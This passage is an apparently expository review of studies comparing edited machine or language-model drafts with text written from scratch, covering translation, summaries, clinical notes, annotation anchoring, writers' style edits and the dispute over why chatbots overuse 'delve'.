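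Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, used a measure that captures this kind of repetition. For a source word $s$ with translations $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, the word translation entropy is

$$H(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid s)\, \log_2 p(t_i \mid s)$$

where $p(t_i \mid s)$ is the share of occurrences that the translator rendered as $t_i$. If *jedoch* appears every time, the entropy is zero. If a translator uses it ten times and the other two words five times each, the entropy is 1.5. Now suppose an editor starts from the machine's version and changes three of the 20, two to *allerdings* and one to *aber*. The entropy is about 0.75, halfway between the machine and the translator.

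Volkart and Bouillon applied the measure to real translation jobs from the European Investment Bank, a sports organization and an insurance company, all into French. Entropy in the edited texts was 1.5 percent lower than in texts translated from scratch at the bank, not a significant difference, and about 7.8 percent lower at the other two. The researchers could also generate new output from the translation service DeepL for the bank and the sports organization, and its entropy was 22 to 26 percent lower than that of the texts translated from scratch. If the drafts the editors worked from were similar to this output, the editors had restored most of the lost variety.

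The results for sentence structure were mixed. At the bank, the edited translations reordered words more than the translations written from scratch did. On a measure based on grammatical structure, the edited texts were closer to their sources in all three organizations, though again not significantly at the bank.

Studying real jobs avoids the artificial conditions of an experiment, but here the edited and scratch translations had different source texts. An organization may well send its more routine documents for machine translation, and these probably call for less varied wording. Entropy adjusts for which words occur in the source, but not for how repetitively the source uses them. *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, an earlier pilot by Volkart and Bouillon, also found lower variety and density, but it used documents from the same bank, so it isn't independent confirmation.

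Clients sometimes want less variety. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, mixed scratch translations with raw machine output and told professional raters that all of it came from a machine. The raters found similar numbers of segments with omissions, typographical problems and wrong terminology in both. In the French document, the human translator and the machine had used different terms for "sole proprietorship". A rater marked the human's term as an error because it differed from the three instances before it. Two names for one legal form could confuse a customer reading an insurance document. Toral also acknowledges that technical translation values consistency.

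### What readers prefer

Reader preferences vary with the text and with what people know about it, so they don't show whether edited machine translations are better than translations written from scratch. Toral reviews four studies from 2009 to 2015. In Fiederer and O'Brien's study of a software manual, 63 percent of participants' favorites were written from scratch and 37 percent were edited. Participants had rated the two equally for clarity, the edited text higher for accuracy and the text written from scratch higher for style. Green and colleagues found the opposite preference with Wikipedia articles. People recruited online ranked the edited versions significantly higher in all three languages, but they judged isolated sentences, so they couldn't notice repetition across a text.

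Bowker asked members of two language minorities in Canada to choose between translations of short government texts, taking into account how much time and money each had taken. Among English speakers, 87 percent chose an edited version and 8 percent chose the translation written from scratch. French speakers preferred the translation written from scratch by 71 to 29 percent, or by 56 to 44 percent when Bowker excluded people who worked with language professionally.

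Researchers disagree on how to read the fourth study. Bowker and Buitrago Ciro offered Spanish-speaking immigrants four versions of texts about a library. Readers chose the scratch translation 42 percent of the time, the fully edited version 24 percent, the lightly edited version 25 percent and the raw output 9 percent. Toral adds the two edited versions together and finds a slight lead for editing. Daems and colleagues compare 42 with 24 and see a clear preference for scratch. Because the choices for editing were split between two versions, the data can't show whether readers would prefer the scratch translation if offered only one edited version alongside it.

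### Literary translation

Fiction is a harder test, because a translator often has to invent something. Researchers mark passages in the source where a translator might need a creative solution, then count "creative shifts", the places where the translation departs from a literal rendering. Guerberof Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, combined these counts with error counts for a science-fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut. Creativity was highest in the translations written from scratch, lower in the edited ones and lowest in the raw machine output.

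The edited story also had more errors than the version translated from scratch, twice as many in Catalan and three times as many in Dutch, although the same professionals produced both. The professional reviewers called the raw machine output extremely poor. Correcting a draft that bad may leave a translator with less attention for everything else.

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral's follow-up, *To be or not to be*, tested the versions on 223 readers. Catalan readers found the translation written from scratch significantly more engaging than the edited one. Dutch readers found the English original most engaging. They scored the edited translation higher than the one written from scratch, but the differences between the Dutch translations weren't significant, so this is weak evidence in favor of editing.

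The drafts in that work came from neural translation systems that predate today's language models. Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) repeated the creativity measurement with newer drafts in *Extending CREAMT*. Four literary translators worked on excerpts from Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*. They translated one part into Italian from scratch and edited drafts from three language models for the others. The creativity score multiplies the rate of creative shifts by an automatic quality score.

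| First version | Creativity score | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 draft | 26.5% | 64 minutes |
| Mistral-7B draft, after training on fiction | 24.9% | 87 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 draft | 20.1% | 120 minutes |
| None (scratch) | 25.5% | 116 minutes |

With a good draft, the gap in creativity seems to have closed, and the work took little more than half the time. But there were only four translators, so a one-point difference means nothing, and even GPT-3.5's low score may be partly due to chance. The score also counts a shift the same whether the translator invented it or kept it from the model's draft.

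Machine drafts helped the translator in some sentences and held the translator back in others. Mistral translated "the pleeblands", Atwood's name for her cities, with a clumsy literal word, so the editor had to coin a new one. Castaldo and colleagues observed that bad translations of invented words often forced editors to be creative in this way. But for "some cheap do-it-yourself enlightenment handbook", GPT-3.5 wrote *una specie di manuale*, "a sort of handbook", and the editor kept that opening while changing much of what followed. The translator working from scratch began with *uno scadente manuale*, "a shoddy handbook", which is shorter and closer to Atwood's tone.

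Current models still don't match published literary translators. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to translate and revise the openings of 15 recent novels, with no human editing. Fifteen keen readers compared the results with the published English translations, two readers to a book. When comparing passages of about 300 words, they preferred the human version 522 times out of 772. After reading the full excerpts, they preferred it 19 times out of 30, which was not statistically significant.

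The same readers identified the machine version only 17 times out of 30, close to chance. People can therefore prefer a text without being able to tell how it was made, which makes Daems's reader test weaker evidence that editing makes no difference. Readers also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, so some of the preference may reflect their guesses. Automatic measures, including language models acting as judges, favored the machine translations. A developer who uses such a judge to compare edited answers with answers written from scratch could get the opposite result from the one human readers would give.

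The quality of the machine translations also varied more within a book than that of the human translations, so an editor can't assume from excellent first pages that the rest of a draft will be as good.

It's also unclear whether readers want an easier text. *To MT or not to MT* (Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas, 2025), an eye-tracking pilot with eight Dutch readers, found that creative passages took extra effort to read, most of all in the translation from scratch and least in the raw machine output. The extra effort could mean that a passage is rewarding or that it is confusing, and the sample is too small to tell which.

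### From translations to chat answers

The loss of lexical variety should also occur in edited chat answers, because it requires only that a model tends to repeat certain wordings and that editors leave acceptable wording alone. Neither condition depends on a source text. The difference Castilho and colleagues found between light and full editing should appear there too.

The results on length and grammar don't apply directly to edited chat answers, because they measure closeness to a source text in another language, and a chat answer has no such source. An editor might still keep a draft's length and order of points, but researchers would have to measure that by comparing the edited answer with the draft.

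A source text also limits how much two translations can differ, because it fixes the content and most of its order even for someone working from scratch. A person answering a chat prompt from scratch decides what to include, where to start and when to stop, while an editor inherits those decisions from the draft. The gap between edited and scratch text could therefore be much larger in chat than the few percent found in translation. A type-token ratio also wouldn't detect the missing explanation in the leap-year example.

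The favorable error counts are the least safe findings to apply to fine-tuning demonstrations, because someone correcting a chat answer about tax law or a drug interaction has no source text to check it against. Even with a source text, the translators of Vonnegut's story left more errors when they edited a poor machine translation than when they translated from scratch.

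## What editors of language-model drafts miss

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I have my old car resprayed before I sell it?" and the model drafts this invented answer:

> Yes. A full respray costs about $100 and makes a car look years newer. I'd take new photos for the advertisement once the paint has dried.

An editor who doesn't know what a respray costs may leave the draft's price uncorrected, although a full respray normally costs many times that amount. Another editor may correct the price but not think to add that fresh paint can make buyers suspect hidden damage. A third may fix both problems but keep the opening "Yes" and the structure built to support it, even though they would have told a friend not to bother.

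A fact-checker can find errors by reading the finished text, but finding missing content takes a list of what a good answer would include. Detecting a stance that the editor kept from the model's draft, or any other anchoring on the draft, requires comparing edited answers with answers written from scratch.

### Edited summaries had less in them

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 test of edited summaries. The researchers made 100 tasks by pairing news articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words with specific requests, such as a timeline of one person's experiences. One of three OpenAI models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, drafted each summary. The researchers then edited the drafts themselves, making only the changes they considered necessary. Crowdworkers ranked the edited summaries alongside unedited ones, so each edited version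 could be compared with its draft.

| | Edited version better | Draft better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Factual consistency | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Missing information | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Overall quality | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The editors left 37 percent of the drafts unchanged, which explains most of the ties. If identical texts always tied, 30 of the 63 summaries they changed were worse overall than the drafts.

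The researchers say they deleted more than they added because the drafts more often contained something irrelevant than lacked something relevant. Editing shortened the average summary from 115 tokens to 108, or by about 12 tokens for each summary they changed. They suggest that the edited versions lost points for missing information and overall quality because they were shorter.

That could mean the editors cut useful material, or the crowdworkers simply liked longer summaries. The crowdworkers' overall rankings agreed more closely with their rankings for missing information than with those for irrelevant information, so they cared more about coverage than concision. The rankings can't show whether they were right to prefer coverage.

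An editor can recognize an irrelevant sentence by reading it, but has to search a thousand words of source text to find a missing point. Being told to make minimal edits discourages that search.

The differences in the table are small. With only 100 summaries, splits of 30 to 25 and 30 to 20 could easily be chance, so the table is best treated as a pattern to look for in larger studies.

Factual errors also remained in 14 percent of the edited summaries, even though the editors had designed the test and could check the source article. If the figures in the table rest on the same yes-or-no judgment, 18 drafts contained errors, and the editors fixed seven and left 11. They also introduced an error into three summaries that had been accurate. Many of the errors flagged in the test were subtle. For example, one article said that a gold mine had changed hands several times by 2006, but a summary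 put all the sales in 2006.

### Doctors adopted the draft's advice

A draft can change an expert's advice, as a study of replies to patients shows. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients. The doctors first wrote replies as they would at work, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were fit to send. Each doctor answered 26 messages at each stage.

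The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to the originals than to the doctors' own replies. Compared with those replies, GPT-4's drafts offered more education, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next.

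An informative 160-word reply may well serve a patient better than a hurried 34-word one, but the drafts were weakest on the most important part of the reply, which is whether someone with a new symptom should come in today. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more that it could lead to death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. An editor who checks each medical statement can miss this kind of error, because every sentence may be true even when the urgency is wrong.

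When doctors edited model drafts instead of writing from scratch, their agreement with each other on clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit in this consistency, but warn that doctors may be adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Two people who start from the same text will tend to agree whether or not it is right, so agreement between editors is not evidence that their answers are good.

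In working clinics, doctors often change little in the notes that software drafts from recorded appointments. In the 960 notes with editing data in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words, and they left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of words changed. Draft quality alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range, though specialty accounts for some of it.

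Doctors who edit AI-drafted clinical notes mostly change facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzes 200 encounters and reports a frequency of 40.0 percent for edits to orders such as lab tests, 30.3 percent for edits to symptoms, and 7.2 percent for edits to language style. Some doctors reorganized or condensed the text, but a dataset built from such edits would probably present the doctors' facts in wording and structure that came largely from the model.

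Editing removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to catch.

### Anchoring in labels

Anchoring is easier to measure when people choose from a fixed set of labels than when they edit prose. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied grammatical analysis, in which an annotator marks each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. For example, "help" in "you need help" is a noun and the object of "need", but software might label it a verb.

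Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student analyzed the grammar from scratch and a second corrected the analysis. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyzes grammar automatically. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting reference versions, measuring the percentage of words that the parser linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

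| Reference version | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well when students made the reference by correcting a person's analysis. Each scored 6 to 7 points higher when students corrected its own output instead, because they approved choices that students working from a human analysis had rejected. Each also scored 2 to 3 points higher when students corrected the other parser's output, because the two parsers tended to make some of the same choices.

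Higher scores alone could mean that the parsers were right and the human analysis was wrong. To check, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student for each sentence, who hadn't worked on it, judge the disagreements without knowing where each version came from. These judges preferred the human-based version in 57 to 64 percent of cases. The preference rose to 74 to 85 percent where a student had approved a choice that only one of the parsers had made. Students with months of practice had therefore left parser errors uncorrected.

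The parsers predate modern language models, but a more recent experiment with GPT-4 also found a strong effect. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

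When crowd workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, they chose only 40 percent of them. When they could, they chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. An analyst would conclude from the assisted labels that this motive was common in the community, but from the unassisted labels that it was one of the rarest.

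Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than workers without them, and they didn't finish faster, though they felt more confident. The shift shows how much a suggestion can influence people when several answers are defensible, as they usually are when someone decides what a chat answer should cover. Because the task was subjective, the shift doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse.

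### When a draft improves the result

A draft can also help an editor by including a fact they didn't know or a point they would have forgotten. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul manually wrote discharge notes for 50 cases. After an hour's break, they edited a model's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then rated the manually written notes, the raw drafts and the edited notes on a five-point scale, without knowing which was which.

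| | Written from scratch | Raw draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better on all four measures than notes the same physicians had written from scratch, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. But editing made the drafts less complete and less correct, as well as more concise. Editing had a similar effect on the summaries, removing irrelevant material but also reducing coverage.

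The physicians always wrote by hand first, so they already knew the cases when they edited, which probably explains some of the improvement and time saved. The raters also saw each draft six times, once for each physician. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still significantly more useful than the handwritten ones and significantly more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant.

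The researchers also checked the 50 drafts for errors. Six drafts left something out, and 21 of the 36 corresponding handwritten notes left out the same item. Writing from scratch therefore doesn't guarantee completeness, though the other 15 notes did include the missing item. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted this, and the least experienced one left it in. One such error is not enough to estimate how often editors miss invented details.

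An earlier experiment suggests that the editor's knowledge matters. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) asked 72 people with writing experience to summarize either Reddit posts or British news articles. Some wrote from scratch, and others edited a summary by a model or a person. The summaries written from scratch got significantly higher ratings than the edited ones on Reddit posts, but the ratings did not differ significantly on news articles.

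Half the people who summarized news said they lacked background knowledge, for example about cricket or the British government, compared with 8 percent of those who summarized Reddit posts. Lai and colleagues conclude that a draft helps people with unfamiliar topics. Each combination of text and method had only 12 people, so differences in individual skill could also have affected the ratings. The model was much weaker than current ones, so a draft from a current model might close the gap on Reddit posts too.

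One participant, who was editing summaries by human journalists, found that the summaries discouraged independent thinking and said they would "edit a few things, but not add anything major". Nobody had told the participants where the summaries came from. Editors can therefore anchor on human drafts as well as model drafts.

These studies suggest that editing is likely to beat writing from scratch when the draft is based on reliable records, coverage matters, and the writer is rushed or doesn't know the subject well. The Seoul notes fit this description because the software worked from selected hospital records and the physicians spent about a minute on each note. Writing from scratch is safer when the writer knows the subject, the draft is poor, or the answer depends on a judgment, such as how urgent a symptom is. A single answer can combine the two methods. For example, a doctor might use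 a model's draft for general advice on side effects but decide alone whether the patient should come in.

Editors also need to be free to reject a draft, which a contractor paid to edit it may not feel able to do. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a trial at a Dutch-speaking hospital in which 100 clinicians could start from a model's draft or a blank page. They chose the blank page for 42 percent of 919 messages, and when they started from the draft, they usually kept a tenth of it or less. Only about a quarter of all the replies used more than a tenth of the draft.

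### Attempts to reduce anchoring

Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI doesn't seem to make them much less likely to follow it. Schroeder and colleagues found that workers who saw the label "Suggested tags from AI" followed the suggestions about as often as workers who didn't see it. How strongly the screen presents the suggestions may matter more. When the suggested labels were already selected, all five workers agreed with GPT-4 38 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they worked without suggestions.

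Requiring explicit approval isn't enough to prevent anchoring either. Berzak's students had to delete a symbol beside each word to confirm they had checked it, and anchoring was still strong. It might have been worse without this step, but the experiment had no group that skipped it.

Another approach is to highlight likely errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of highlighting with 42 professional editors of machine translations. How well the highlights worked depended on the subject area, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people were only modestly better than automatic ones, which suggests that more accurate highlighting wouldn't help much. Highlights mark words already in the draft, so they do little to help editors notice missing content and may draw attention away from it.

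Having editors think before they read the draft seems the most promising remedy for missing content and inherited stance. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying what people reveal about themselves in text, saw the model's answer only after making their own judgment. This order keeps the first judgment independent, and the model can still catch omissions. For example, the model caught that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggested a vegetarian speaker, which annotators had overlooked. But *WhoSaidIt* doesn't compare this order with showing the model's answer first. Some of Lai's participants chose to write their own summary before looking at the one provided. The researchers recommended trying this as a workflow but didn't test it.

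Having already written their own answer doesn't appear to be enough to keep editors from following a draft's wording. The physicians in Seoul had written up the same cases that morning or afternoon, yet the wording of their edited notes was closer to the drafts than to their own notes. On a scale of shared word sequences from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the physicians' own notes. Five of the six physicians showed a clear pull towards the draft. Comparing the draft with their own note side by side might have worked better than relying on memory.

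These studies also don't test the effect of writing an outline first. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people list the details they wanted in personal texts such as wedding vows. Participants made these lists both when they wrote alone and when they edited a model's draft, so the experiment can't show what difference the list made. The model also received the list before drafting. Giving the model the list could prevent missing content more directly than asking an editor to add it later, but the model would still choose the structure and wording.

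The case for giving editors written feedback first is a little stronger. In HelpSteer3, edits that followed the feedback didn't shorten the drafts on average, while edits that ignored it did. But NVIDIA didn't randomly assign editors to work with or without feedback, and the people who wrote the feedback had read the draft, so they could have missed the same omissions as the editors.

Berzak and colleagues propose giving people a draft only where several programs agree, and having them work from scratch everywhere else. Their data support the idea, because judges only slightly preferred the human-based version when both parsers made the same choice. For chat answers, a developer could have two unrelated models draft each reply and ask a person to write from scratch whenever the drafts give different advice. Nobody in these studies has tried this with chat answers, and it would fail wherever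 both models make the same mistake.

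## Whose style the edited data carries

Edited demonstrations mix the drafting model's style with the editors', while demonstrations written from scratch should get all their style from the people who write them. An editor who corrects every error in a draft still leaves much of its wording in place, so the edited data keeps some of the model's habits, such as a favorite phrase, a standard length, or a bulleted list where a sentence would do. The editors add their own habits in the words they type. If a developer hires a few dozen contractors and gives them all one style guide, their preferences recur across thousands of answers.

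### Tracing a habit to its source

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 edited answers end with "Let me know if you'd like more detail." A developer can't tell from the finished answers alone whether the model or the editor wrote that line. If the drafts were also kept, the developer can check whether the line was already there, and then see which models and editors it appears with most often.

| Source of the habit | Where it appears | What it varies with |
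|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | Words kept from the draft | The model, whoever edits |
| One editor | Words that editor typed | The editor, whichever model wrote the draft |
| Style guide | Words that most editors typed | The date, because the habit starts or stops when the guide changes |

This works only if the developer assigns drafts to editors at random. If one contractor edits everything from one model, the two explanations make the same predictions. Editors also change the style of the data by deletion alone, for example by always cutting the closing line.

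When the drafts are lost, lists of phrases that models overuse can give a rough idea of how much model text remains. *Antislop* (2025) compiles such lists for 67 models by comparing their output with human writing. "Flickered" is among the 120 most overused words for 98.5 percent of the models, and "muttered" for 82 percent. These words are typical of fiction, so a developer collecting tax advice would need a new list. Because many models overuse the same words, a match suggests that a model wrote the text but doesn't identify which one.

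### What professional writers changed

LAMP, a set of 1,057 edited paragraphs, is the most detailed record of skilled editors working on a model's style. To build it, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025, *Can AI writing be salvaged?*) took published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the New Yorker, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote answers averaging 205 words, under instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers, all graduates or students of creative writing programs, edited the answers.

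The researchers didn't decide in advance what counts as a fault. They asked eight writers to edit 200 paragraphs and label each problem in their own words, which produced about 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven kinds of fault, keeping only those that at least four writers had noticed:

- awkward word choice (28 percent of the later edits)
- poor sentence structure (20 percent)
- unnecessary exposition (18 percent)
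- clichés (17 percent)
- purple prose, meaning writing so ornate that it distracts
- a lack of specific detail
- inconsistent tense

When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages that one writer marked overlapped with another's by 57 percent on average, and by only 23 percent when the label for the fault also had to match. One writer averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about six.

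Their replacements also differed. All three editors objected to a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers "barreling over one another", and the third deleted it. Differences between editors can therefore restore some variety to the data, but only where they make changes.

The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph. Of these, 74 percent were replacements, 18 percent deletions and 8 percent insertions. An edit counted as an insertion if it removed nothing or added at least 40 characters net, so some replacements also made the text longer. About 70 percent of the replacements and insertions roughly kept the original meaning, although the researchers call the line between keeping and changing meaning fuzzy.

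Many of the models' habits remained after editing. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that were common in the drafts but rarer in the published paragraphs. The writers edited 54 percent of phrases built like "a mix of pride and", but only 27 percent of phrases built like "a moment of genuine connection". These were trained writers whose whole task was to improve the prose, so contractors told to edit lightly would probably leave more of these patterns in place.

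The three models had similar faults in similar proportions. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the companies' training data overlaps, or that one model learned from another's output. They also say that all three companies buy preference data through Scale AI, a data-labeling firm, and probably share some of its workers. If so, part of a drafting model's apparent style may come from the preferences of contractors who rated answers years ago.

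### Whether the edits brought the text closer to human writing

Twelve of the writers later ranked versions of 200 paragraphs from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), without knowing how each version was made. The writers' edits averaged 1.5, a language model's edits 2.0, and the unedited drafts 2.5. No one judged a paragraph they had worked on. But the judges came from the same group as the editors and had learned the same seven faults, so the rankings may reflect that group's shared taste more than what other readers want.

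The follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), used an expanded LAMP of 1,282 pairs to train reward models that judge writing quality. The best one favored a published author's paragraph over a model's imitation 99.8 percent of the time. But it matched the votes of ordinary users on a public chatbot-comparison site only 51 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Those votes may be noisy, since no system in the comparison reached 60 percent. Still, professional writers' edits may not move answers towards what a developer's users prefer.

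The original study compared the models' drafts with the published paragraphs, but didn't rank the edited drafts against the published paragraphs. The reward model gives indirect evidence. It was trained only on drafts and edited drafts, yet it could separate human writing from machine writing almost perfectly, so the edits must have removed something that marks machine text. It was much worse at telling good human writing from better human writing. When it compared an award-winning author's paragraph with a student's imitation, it picked the author's 67 percent of the time.

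Before using the model to score human writing, the researchers added 180 paragraphs that people had written from scratch, 100 of them by award-winning authors. Edited drafts show what is wrong with a model's prose, but they contain few examples of what an excellent writer would do instead. A developer with a mostly edited dataset could likewise add a small number of very good demonstrations written from scratch.

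Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit drafts, using the writers' edits as examples. Each model produced 20 edited versions of a draft, and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. Nine professional writers gave this version an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the draft. The random edit ranked only slightly better than the draft, even though the researchers had discarded any edit that scored below the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from generating many versions and selecting the highest-scoring one.

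### Three answers to the same prompt

LAMP covers literary prose. The closest equivalent for ordinary requests to an assistant is Beemo, which Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built from 2,187 prompts in No Robots, a fine-tuning dataset. Each prompt already had an answer that a person wrote from scratch. One of ten open models drafted a second answer, and a team of 25 experienced editors corrected it to make a third. The table gives the average length of each version in tokens.

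| Type of request | Written from scratch | Draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 89 | 186 | 128 |
| Question about a supplied text | 27 | 83 | 61 |
| Summary | 74 | 143 | 98 |
| Open-ended writing | 226 | 306 | 278 |
| Rewriting a supplied text | 241 | 250 | 243 |
| All | 153 | 216 | 184 |

Overall, the editors removed about half of the extra length. They shortened summaries and answers to open questions by nearly a third, but open-ended writing by only 9 percent. Rewritten texts shrank by 3 percent, because those drafts were already about as long as the scratch answers. Anchoring doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. The scratch answers came from different people working under different instructions, and those writers may have preferred to be brief. Artemova and colleagues also dropped drafts that needed no changes and drafts that needed too many.

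Programs that detect machine-written text provide another measure of how much the editors changed the drafts. One of them, Binoculars, scored 84 percent at distinguishing scratch answers from drafts, but only 61 percent at distinguishing them from edited answers. The score is the chance that, given one randomly chosen text of each kind, the program rates the scratch answer as more human, so 50 percent is guessing. By this measure, editing made the text look mostly human.

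A simpler detector, which measures how predictable a text is to the model Qwen2-7B, gave the opposite result. It scored 78 percent at telling answers written from scratch from edited ones and 69 percent at telling edited answers from drafts, so the edited answers looked more like the drafts than like the answers written from scratch. This is probably the more useful measure for fine-tuning, because the training loss also depends on how predictable each token is.

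A heavily edited draft can keep the model's ideas. Artemova and colleagues recommended changing 20 to 40 percent of each draft, but the editors changed an average of 70 percent. (A text-matching program measured the changes, so this figure isn't comparable with the edit rates in translation studies.) Several editors found it easier to rewrite whole sections than to fix parts of them. They still reported that the core content of the answer stayed the same.

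### The habits of a small group

Writing from scratch avoids the drafting model's habits but makes the data depend more on the people who write it. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets of language exercises written by crowdworkers, a few of whom had produced most of the examples. Models were more accurate when the input identified who had written each example. They could also learn to recognize the most productive writers, and they often did worse on examples from people whose work wasn't in the training data.

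The models had therefore learned individual habits along with the task. They were small models from 2019 that chose answers instead of writing them. A current model would probably pick up such habits more easily, since fine-tuning a chatbot trains it to reproduce every word of the text. This is a reason to test a model on prompts and answers from contractors who wrote none of its training data.

An edited dataset can depend on a few people too. Five of LAMP's 18 writers edited 57 percent of the paragraphs, and some deleted much more than others. But a prolific editor affects only the words they change, not every word of an answer as a prolific writer does. Editing therefore reduces the influence of individual contractors and increases that of the drafting model. A developer with 15 contractors and drafts from ten unrelated models might conceivably get a more varied dataset from editing than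 from writing from scratch, although the models' shared habits make this less likely.

### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known claim about contractors' style concerns the word "delve". In abstracts in the medical database PubMed, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, presumably because researchers were writing with ChatGPT. The journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation in the Guardian in April 2024. According to Willison's summary in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, AI companies hire people in countries such as Nigeria to compare answers, and formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary. If those workers preferred answers containing "delve", the model would learn to use it.

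Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for signs of this in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. But the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. In a separate collection, mostly of news, "delve" occurs about twice per million words. At that rate, the texts from one country would contain one or two examples, too few to detect even a threefold difference between countries.

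*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) also rejects Hern's claim as unsupported by corpus evidence. In a large news corpus, "delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023. These yearly totals show when the phrase spread, but settling the dispute would require comparing countries before ChatGPT's release, using far more text than the International Corpus provides.

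The size of the effect is a stronger objection, at least to the idea that the model copied contractors' own writing. Juzek and Ward found that GPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words when writing scientific abstracts, compared with about 0.3 times in PubMed abstracts overall. No regional variety of English is likely to use the word several hundred times as often as another. Ratings could have a larger effect than copying, because a slight preference for a word, repeated over many comparisons, can make a model use it far more often than any rater would.

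Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the ratings explanation. They gave thousands of abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2 to continue, one from before Meta's fine-tuning and preference training and one from after, and noted which words the later version used more. "Nuanced", for instance, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then made pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few, leaving out "delve" and other notorious examples. Participants from the Global South, 90 percent of them in Africa, chose the version they preferred.

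After Juzek and Ward removed careless participants, 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 choices favored the abstract with more of the overused words. They report this as highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, and each person made up to 20. Their second analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is still plausible. An earlier experiment with participants in India was inconclusive.

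Even a solid preference wouldn't show that regional English caused it, because the experiment had no raters from Britain or the United States for comparison. Juzek and Ward say that age, location, dialect or the task itself could explain the result. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract, wherever they live, may treat impressive words as a sign of quality.

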